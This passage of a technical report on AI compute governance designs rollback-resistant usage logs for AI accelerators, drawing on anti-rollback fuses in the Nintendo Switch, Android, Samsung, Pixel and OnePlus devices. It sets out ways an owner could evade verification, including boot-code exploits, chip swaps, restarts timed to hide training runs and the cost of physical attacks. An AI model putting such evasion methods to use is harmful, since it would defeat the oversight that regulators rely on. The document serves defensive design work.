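The Nintendo Switch, which went on sale in March 2017, has an NVIDIA Tegra X1 processor. JonLuca explains in *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses* that the boot loader checks the processor's fuses to stop owners from installing older firmware. Switchbrew's *Fuses*, a reference page by hobbyists, identifies two groups of fuses reserved for this purpose, with 64 fuses in total.

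Each firmware version requires a certain number of burned fuses. The boot loader burns any that are missing, but if too many are already burned, the console won't start. The first version required one burned fuse, and version 21, from late 2025, required 22. Nintendo therefore used about 2.4 fuses a year, and at that rate the remaining 42 would last into the 2040s.

Not every update burns a fuse. Versions 20.0.0 through 20.5.0 all have an expected count of 21 burned fuses, so the fuses don't stop an owner from downgrading within that range. Likewise, if a usage log burns a fuse only at boot, the counter can't show the order of states saved between boots.

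The most important attack on the Switch used a flaw in the recovery mode of its read-only boot code. An owner could start other software before the console reached the fuse check, and that software could load firmware without running the check. Nintendo couldn't repair the read-only code in consoles it had already sold, though JonLuca reports that later units have a hardware fix. Switchbrew describes how the Tegra chip can also apply small corrections to its boot code from data in fuses.

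The weakness was that the owner could run code before the fuse check. The fuses and the check still worked. A console that starts normally still rejects official firmware that expects fewer blown fuses than the console has.

For an accelerator, the code that runs before the log check needs at least as much scrutiny as the counter, because an owner who takes control at that stage might be able to skip the logging as well as the check. The code should be short, and the designer should reserve some fuses for correcting it.

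### Android's rollback index

Google's rules for Android phones address a different attacker. *Use Verified Boot* gives the example of a malicious program that has taken control of a phone but would lose that control at the next restart. The program installs an older version of Android with a known flaw, restarts the phone, and uses the flaw to make its control permanent.

To prevent this, each signed system image carries a rollback index, a number that its maker raises after fixing a security flaw. The phone stores the highest index it has seen. If r is the image's index and s the stored one, the phone accepts the image only if

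r ≥ s

The phone can keep several such indexes for different parts of its software. XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie* reports that Google made rollback protection mandatory for phones that launch with Android 9.

A phone treats two images with the same index as equally acceptable, so the rule blocks downgrades only if the maker raises the index. Copperhead, a company that developed a hardened version of Android, says phone makers are reluctant to raise it because they may want to test old releases on their devices. As a result, a phone with a working counter can still accept old software with known flaws. On an accelerator, the logging circuit should raise the index automatically, so that no company has to decide each time whether to inconvenience its customers.

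Google's *Device Integrity* calls for "tamper-evident storage", meaning only that the bootloader can detect tampering "from inside Android". A phone can meet that requirement without resisting someone who removes the memory chip. Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge demonstrated such an attack on an iPhone 5c in 2016, when he reset its count of passcode attempts by restoring its off-chip memory. Apple's later counter hardware addresses this weakness.

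The same Google document requires a phone to ask for physical confirmation before it unlocks its bootloader. Android therefore treats the presence of a person holding the phone as a sign that the request is genuine. A usage log has to be protected from the person who holds the hardware, so compliance with Android's rules doesn't show that a counter would protect an accelerator from its owner.

### Samsung's and Google's phones

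Samsung uses fuses to store the lowest bootloader version that a phone will accept. Samsung's *Hardware-Backed Security* says the company sets this number when it first installs the software and adjusts it after specific updates.

Samsung also has a fuse called the Knox Warranty Bit, which records that a phone has run unapproved software. The phone burns the fuse when it detects, for example, an unsigned kernel (the core of the operating system). From then on, the phone can't decrypt data protected by keys tied to the fuse. The owner may still be able to use the phone after a factory reset, but can't use Samsung Pay or create a separate work profile.

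This fuse is useful when evidence of tampering matters more than stopping the machine. An accelerator could burn a similar fuse if someone presented a stale log, and include the fuse's value in every later report. But one fuse can mark a chip only once, and an honest operator might also present an old log after a disk failure. A short row of fuses would be better because the verifier could distinguish a single incident from repeated ones.

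Google raised the anti-rollback limit on its Pixel 6 phones with Android 13 in August 2022. Google's documents describe an anti-rollback counter, while a press report, *Google gives developers a way to sidestep Android 13's one-way update* (2022), says the protection burns fuses in the phone's main chip. Google raised the limit on the Pixel 6 again 33 months later, in May 2025, when it also raised the limit on the Pixel 8. It raised the limit on the Pixel 10 in May 2026.

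Some app developers still needed Android 12 for testing. Google's *Developer Support images for Pixel* describes versions of Android 12 with a repaired bootloader and the new counter value. The phone accepts these because they meet the new minimum, but it still rejects ordinary Android 12 images. Google could therefore bring back the old features without bringing back the flaw or lowering the counter. The repair entry for a lost log works on the same principle.

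### The OnePlus updates of January 2026

On 19 January 2026, Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* reported that updates for several OnePlus phones, including the OnePlus 13, 13T and 15, burned a fuse to block older software. The report relied on the website DroidWin and a member of the XDA forum. 9to5Google's *OnePlus update starts bricking phones when you try to install older software* said that installing an older version could leave a phone unable to start, and that unofficial repair tools would then fail.

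OnePlus later confirmed that it had blocked downgrades. In a statement that Android Authority published on 27 January in *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026), the company said it had "temporarily paused" them to improve security and would restore them in its next routine update. Until then, customers who wanted to downgrade could contact support. OnePlus also told Android Authority that the statement applied to its international software, although earlier reports had concerned only the Chinese version.

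The statement doesn't mention fuses, and it refers to builds numbered 16.0.2.50x, whereas the reports named builds beginning with 16.0.3. The block is well established, but only community reports support the claim that it uses a fuse.

The block could be temporary even if those reports are right and nobody can undo a burned fuse, because OnePlus could release older software that carries the new security number, as Google did for Pixel developers. DroidWin's *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!* says that the company withdrew its downgrade packages and later began to release packages again, which would fit this explanation but doesn't prove it.

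### From firmware versions to log entries

Firmware counters in consoles and phones show that fuses can hold a count for years in customers' hands. None of these products burns fuses nearly as often as once an hour, so they are not evidence that a chip can do that reliably.

| Device | Room in the counter | Observed use | Time to fill at one step an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | About 80 steps | One step per dashboard update | 3.3 days |
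| Nintendo Switch | 64 steps | About 2.4 a year | 2.7 days |
| Pixel 6 | Not published | August 2022 and May 2025 | Unknown |
| Samsung phones | Not published | After specific updates | Unknown |

An accelerator with hourly checkpoints would need 8,760 steps a year, about 3,600 times as many as the Switch uses, so console and phone fuses are a precedent only for counting rare events.

A console owner usually attacks one device, while a data-centre owner may have to attack thousands. The larger number does little to help the defender if a flaw in the boot code can be exploited through software, because the owner can then automate the attack and repeat it on each additional accelerator with almost no effort.

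Physical attacks cost more, but perhaps not enough to deter every owner. If an attack takes a technician two hours per accelerator, attacking 10,000 accelerators would take 20,000 hours, or a year's work for about ten people. At $100 an hour, the labour would cost $2 million, less than one percent of the accelerators' $300 million price (at $30,000 each). The owner would also lose some chips to botched attempts and have to keep ten technicians quiet for a year. The risk of a leak might well deter an owner who fears discovery, but the cost would not deter a government that doesn't care about discovery.

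The data-centre owner also has a harder task after the attack succeeds. A console owner only needs a machine that runs the software they want, while the data-centre owner has to keep sending the verifier signed reports that look normal, possibly from thousands of chips. If the chip signs a measurement of its firmware, modified firmware will change that measurement unless the attacker also controls the code that takes it.

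The public record probably understates what a determined attacker could do. Anyone can buy a console for a few hundred dollars, and hobbyists often publish their methods. Few outsiders can afford to experiment on accelerators, and an owner who broke one to hide a training run would have good reason to keep the method secret. The lack of a published attack on an accelerator's counter would therefore be weaker evidence that it is secure than the lack of one on a popular console.

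### What honest owners pay

Honest owners of consoles and phones sometimes have good reasons to go back to old firmware. A new version may drain the battery, break an app or fail to start. PhoneArena's *Latest OxygenOS updates turn OnePlus phones into bricks* reports that OnePlus paused two updates after some phones had trouble restarting. Blocking rollback of usage logs causes honest owners fewer problems, because an old log rarely offers them anything that the current one lacks. The main exception is a backup restored after a disk failure, which the owner can declare.

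How a device responds to old software matters as much as whether it accepts the software. *I've been a OnePlus fan for 12 years* (Android Authority, 2026), an opinion piece, contrasts phones that become unusable with phones that only show an error message. An accelerator that finds a stale log should likewise refuse to compute but still accept the current log, or an approved repair, without being returned to the factory.

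A device can also lock itself out when nobody has tried to downgrade it. Pixel phones keep two copies of their system software so that they can fall back on the previous version if a new one fails. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* warns that after the May 2025 and May 2026 updates, the spare copy still contains an older bootloader. If the owner then installs a build that fails to start, the phone tries the spare copy and can't start from that either. Google tells owners who install software manually to update the spare copy as well.

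Accelerator makers can avoid this problem by replacing every recovery copy before raising the firmware counter. Similarly, if a log is backed up on a second disk, the accelerator should save new entries to both disks before it advances the counter. Otherwise, a single disk failure could leave it with only an outdated copy of the log, which it must reject.

Repair depends heavily on who has the tools. The same opinion piece praises Google for offering a public web tool for restoring Pixels. But Android Authority's *Pixel 10's May update blocks Android downgrades, recovery issues remain unresolved* (2026) reports complaints that some phones can still end up repairable only with Google's internal tools. OnePlus sent owners of disabled phones to its support service, and Beebom noted that the company hadn't said whether repairs would be free.

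According to DroidWin, the only way to reset the reported OnePlus fuse is to replace the phone's motherboard. That is an expensive repair for a phone owner, but an accelerator's owner might swap the chip to get a blank counter. The replacement chip must therefore have a different signing key, and the verifier must link the new chip to the old one in its inventory. Otherwise, an owner could present the swap as a repair and leave the old chip's last log entries behind.

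Governments should also decide in advance who may raise the counter and why. 9to5Google noted that Google had announced the Pixel 6 change and given a security reason, while OnePlus's reason was unclear at first. The opinion piece suggested that OnePlus mainly wanted to stop traders from importing its cheaper Chinese phones and installing the international software. This is unconfirmed, but an accelerator maker could have a similar commercial interest in making used chips harder to resell. A rule that requires a fuse counter for usage logs should therefore forbid the manufacturer from using the counter for anything else.

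Permanent marks also lower a device's resale value. A used Samsung phone can't use Samsung Pay if a previous owner burned its warranty fuse. The buyer of a used accelerator would need to know how many fuses remain and whether the log has unexplained gaps. The chip could report both in a signed statement before the sale, and the verifier could confirm that any gaps date from the seller's ownership.

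## What decides between the designs

Nearly every design so far can stop or detect a rollback. They differ in how much of the recent log they leave unprotected, what happens to an honest owner whose machine breaks, and whether they need a network or new hardware. Which difference matters most depends on the rule that the log supports.

### How much log an owner can afford to erase

A limit on computing shows how much a loss window helps a cheating owner. According to Ansari, the EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak rate of an H100, a run of that size takes 2.8 million accelerator-hours, or 28 hours on 100,000 accelerators. To hide the run, the owner has to erase all 2.8 million hours from the logs, and each restart of one accelerator erases at most one loss window.

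Smaller jobs involve fewer restarts. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, typically needs less than 1 percent of the computing of the original training.

| Loss window | Restarts to hide a run of 10²⁵ operations | Restarts to hide fine-tuning with 10²³ operations |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 167 million | 1.7 million |
| One hour | 2.8 million | 28,000 |
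| One day | 116,000 | 1,200 |
| One week | 17,000 | 170 |

A verifier can use these figures only if it knows how many restarts to expect from an honest owner.

### How often honest accelerators restart

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, that is about 10,500 interruptions a year for 100,000 GPUs. The paper also puts the failure rate for 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes, or about 29,200 a year. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days among 504 Nvidia B200s, which scales to about 22,400 a year for 100,000 GPUs. Scaling up in this way is reasonable because, as *SPARe* (2026) notes, earlier research found that the mean time between failures is inversely proportional to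 the number of GPUs in a job.

A job can be interrupted without the accelerator restarting. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two figures for the share of failures that operators can fix by restarting the software on the same hardware: 22.7 percent across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs. The other 27 to 77 percent may need a reset, a repair or a replacement. Lablup's cluster fits this range, since eight of its 17 failures had error codes that call for a GPU reset or a server reboot.

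A fault in one GPU can also force its neighbours to restart. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the staff of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, reset whole servers to keep each server's software consistent. If all eight accelerators in a server restart each time, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators has between 23,000 and 181,000 unplanned restarts a year. The earlier assumption of one restart per accelerator, or 100,000 a year, is within this range.

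Delta also had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, from causes such as network faults and a tornado. If each one restarted every accelerator, a fleet with the same outage rate would have about 340,000 more restarts a year. But these would come in three or four batches, which a verifier could check against the operator's public outage notices.

A loss window of an hour therefore looks acceptable for large training runs. Hiding such a run takes at least 15 times as many restarts as individual failures cause in a year in an honest fleet of 100,000 accelerators. With a window of a day, the 116,000 restarts needed could be mistaken for ordinary failures. Even an hour is too long for fine-tuning, because the 28,000 restarts needed to hide it are near the bottom of the honest range. A rule that covers fine-tuning needs one-minute checkpoints or a charge for every restart.

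A boot counter should not advance when only the software restarts. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a job on 1,000 GPUs that went through 28 runs in 10 days, partly because engineers kept stopping it to improve the code. At that rate, a counter that advanced with each run would use up 256 fuses in about three months. The designer can reduce the count further by giving the logging circuit its own reset line, so that resetting the GPU doesn't clear the log's latest hash.

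### A running total or an itemized log

A protected total that the accelerator raises in advance is enough for a cap on computing, however long the loss window is. But nobody can tell from a total whether the hours went into a declared training run or a secret one.

An itemized log might show whether a chip was used for AI training. O'Gara and colleagues list quantities that a secure meter could count, including arithmetic operations, memory transfers and traffic leaving the chip. Recording five of these counts every hour, at eight bytes each, would take less than two megabytes over five years, so storage is no obstacle. Ansari reports that classifiers using similar signals identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against owners who disguise their work.

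The choice of design depends more on this missing evidence than on any question about memory cells. If developers can disguise training as other work, an itemized log adds little to a total, and a regulator could use the cheaper counter. Two teams could test this before anyone changes a chip. One would train models while trying to make the meters' readings look like other work, and the other would try to identify the training from the readings.

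### Halt or flag

If an accelerator restarts and can't show that its log is current, it can either halt, meaning it won't compute, or continue and flag the problem to the verifier. The table shows how often each rule would affect honest owners in a fleet of 100,000 accelerators. It counts events, so an accelerator that fails twice is counted twice.

| Rule | Stopped per year | Flagged per year |
|---|---|---|
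| Halt after every unplanned restart until the verifier approves | 23,000 to 181,000 | 0 |
| Flag every unplanned restart | 0 | 23,000 to 181,000 |
| Halt for good after a power cut between raising the counter and saving the log, with hourly saves | 1 to 5 | 0 |
| The same, with saves every minute | 40 to 300 | 0 |
| Halt only if the protected state or the latest log is missing | about 1,100 | 0 |
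| Flag only if the protected state or the latest log is missing | 0 | about 1,100 |

The third and fourth rows assume a tenth of a second between the two steps, as before. The last two assume that 0.1 percent of security chips and 1 percent of log disks fail each year, and that each disk serves eight accelerators.

A halt wastes little computing time if the verifier answers within seconds, but much more if a person has to act. According to *SIGMA* (2025), one operator at first took about 55 hours to return a faulty server to service, and about five after automating the work. The fleet would lose 1.1 percent of its computing time to 181,000 halts of 55 hours each, or 0.1 percent if each lasted five hours.

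The delay matters more in a training run where every accelerator has to wait for the slowest. With one failure every 18 minutes, each minute added to the delay uses up another 5.6 percent of the whole cluster's time, unless a spare takes over from the halted accelerator. Salpekar and colleagues already keep spare GPUs ready to avoid such waits.

Halting also lets the verifier disable machines by withholding approval. Ansari expects many states to object to another government having that power. Slowing the machines is a milder option. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU with an expired licence drops to 1 percent of its performance. An accelerator with missing state could still run diagnostics at that speed, but 100,000 of them would do the work of only 1,000.

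Flags do honest owners little harm if the verifier only adds time to their total for each one. Adding an hour for each of 181,000 restarts raises the fleet's total by 0.02 percent. The verifier should not accuse owners of cheating based on flags, because honest failures cluster on a few machines. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes one server that lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months. A verifier that accused every owner whose accelerator had three unexplained restarts would mostly find bad hardware. However, an owner could also use a machine's history of faults to hide cheating, so the verifier should require the operator to repair or retire such a machine.

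The accelerator should halt only if the protected state is missing. If that state is intact, the accelerator should continue and charge the missing time to the owner. Under these assumptions, this rule would stop about 100 accelerators a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month reported by IBM. If operators' hardware fails at anything like that rate, they would hardly notice 100 more repairs a year.

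### Networks, motives and chips already sold

An accelerator that can reach its verifier at every boot needs no protected memory for its log. AI developers may refuse the connection because it gives thieves another way to steal a model, and O'Gara and colleagues want governance hardware to accommodate isolated sites when possible. A slow link would remove much of this risk. Hourly reports from 100,000 accelerators total 17.6 megabytes an hour, and a two-terabyte model would take 13 years to leak at that speed. A thief could still send out a password or a design document in seconds. Regulators should ask operators which sites would refuse even a slow outgoing link, because only those sites need protection that works entirely offline.

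Other machines can replace the verifier only if the owner doesn't control too many of them, because one owner can reset every machine in a data hall at once.

The owner's motives matter as much as the network. If the owner doesn't fear discovery, the design has to make the attack itself expensive. Rohlf (2024), a critic of hardware-based AI governance, argues that designers should assume an adversary will find any flaw, and that the cost of an attack should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. Ansari is more hopeful, arguing that laboratory attacks on thousands of individual chips would be uneconomic even for a state. Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture more serious because it could affect an entire production run.

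Separate keys for each accelerator meet Rohlf's test only if the accelerators' shared firmware has no flaw. Attackers usually broke into game consoles through such flaws, and Rohlf adds that a flaw is hard to patch when the adversary holds the device. Checkpoints stored outside the owner's reach handle this problem better than any local counter, because if an owner finds a flaw in June, the checkpoints from January to May still show what the log contained. Chipmakers could narrow the disagreement by giving independent laboratories accelerators to attack and publishing the cost of the attacks per chip.

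Far fewer of the designs are available for chips already sold. Ansari cites an estimate that new on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, an owner can do undeclared work on older chips, and Rohlf thinks a mechanism gives no protection if some equally capable chips lack it.

A firmware update that signs checkpoints and sends them out is the quickest option for older chips because it needs no new memory, but it would have to rely on existing performance counters. Ansari considers those counters adequate for domestic regulation of cooperative companies in the near term, but recommends stronger hardware for international verification.

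### The designs side by side

The table applies the component ratings from earlier sections to the reference accelerator. An owner could defeat any of the designs by extracting the accelerator's signing key or taking over its logging firmware, so the fourth column lists only other attacks.

| Design | Updates available over five years | Loss window | What the owner must defeat | Network | New parts |
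|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritable memory on the die | 158 million with 158 slots of MRAM | About a second | The die | No | Memory that leading processes don't yet offer |
| Memory die in the package | The same with MRAM | About a second | The link's key, held in both dies | No | A small extra die |
| 256 fuses on a schedule | 256 | 7.1 days | The burning or reading of fuses | No | None if the fuses are spare |
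| 131,400 fuses in groups of three | 43,800 | An hour | The burning or reading of fuses | No | A large fuse array on a new die |
| One fuse per boot | 256 boots | Time since the last boot | The burning or reading of fuses | No | None if the fuses are spare |
| Fuses with 180-hour allowances | 256, of which it needs 244 | None for the total, 180 hours for entries | The burning or reading of fuses | No | None if the fuses are spare |
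| Replay-protected flash | Up to 4.29 billion | A minute or less | The key that both chips share | No | A suitable flash chip |
| TPM or secure element | 100,000 to 1.4 million | Two minutes to an hour | The pairing key | No | A security chip |
| Battery-backed cells | No practical limit | About a second | The die | No | A battery and separately powered cells |
| Flash in a sealed enclosure | 100,000 or more | An hour, or less with a capacitor | The enclosure | No | Enclosure, sensors and flash |
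| Quorum of other machines | No practical limit | Time since the last saved checkpoint | Enough members, or everyone's power supply | Yes | Members outside the owner's control, or protected anchors |
| Checkpoints to a verifier | No practical limit | Time since the last one received | The verifier's records | Yes | None |

Any design that needs neither a network nor new parts leaves at least a week of log entries exposed to rollback. Combining two of the cheapest designs in the table leaves fewer entries exposed.

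### A layered design for the reference accelerator

The first layer is the hash chain. While the accelerator runs, it keeps the latest hash in working memory and never reads it back from disk, so changing files on the disk doesn't affect the next entry.

The second layer is a fuse counter that advances at each boot. When the count is 40, the accelerator accepts a stored log only if its last entry is numbered 40, so it rejects a log from boot 39 or earlier. It then burns a fuse, writes an entry numbered 41, and starts work. If a power cut leaves the log and the count mismatched, the accelerator requests the verifier's permission to continue.

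The third layer is an hourly checkpoint to the verifier, which returns a signed receipt. The accelerator stops after 24 hours without a receipt. An owner could get around this limit by restarting every 23 hours, so each receipt also carries the boot number, and the accelerator does not run if its newest receipt is more than three boots old. After losing contact, it can therefore work for at most 96 hours: 24 in the current run and 24 after each of three restarts.

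The chain fails when a power cut erases its latest hash from working memory. The counter fails if a fuse doesn't burn and the accelerator doesn't detect it. The checkpoints fail if the network goes down or somebody destroys the verifier's records. For each failure, the table gives the most log that an owner could remove while the rest still passes every remaining check, assuming one restart a month.

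| What fails | Worst undetected loss |
|---|---|
| Hash in working memory | 1 hour |
| Boot counter | None while the accelerator keeps running |
| Checkpoints | None while the accelerator keeps running |
| Hash and counter | 1 hour |
| Hash and checkpoints, network down | 24 hours per restart, 96 in all |
| Hash and checkpoints, verifier's records destroyed | 730 hours |
| Counter and checkpoints | None until the next power cut |
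| All three | The whole log, up to 43,800 hours |

The owner can cut the power at any time, so the rows without a loss provide little assurance. The counter adds little while the verifier has good records, because the loss is an hour with or without it. It is valuable when those records are gone, because it then limits the loss to the current run. A second copy of the checkpoints, held by someone independent of the verifier, would make being left without records much less likely.

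The table lists the failures separately, but a single flaw in the accelerator's firmware could disable both the chain and the counter check and let the owner sign false entries. The verifier's old checkpoints would then protect only the entries they already cover.

The boot counter needs few fuses on a training cluster. At the highest failure rate above, an accelerator has about nine unplanned restarts in five years. Outages like Delta's add 17 and monthly maintenance adds 60, for a total of 86. In groups of three, 256 fuses can count only 85 restarts, so a cautious designer would provide 512. If the verifier adds an hour for each of the 26 unplanned restarts, an honest owner's total rises by 0.06 percent. A cloud provider that restarts its accelerators twice a day should use replay-protected flash or a security chip for this layer.
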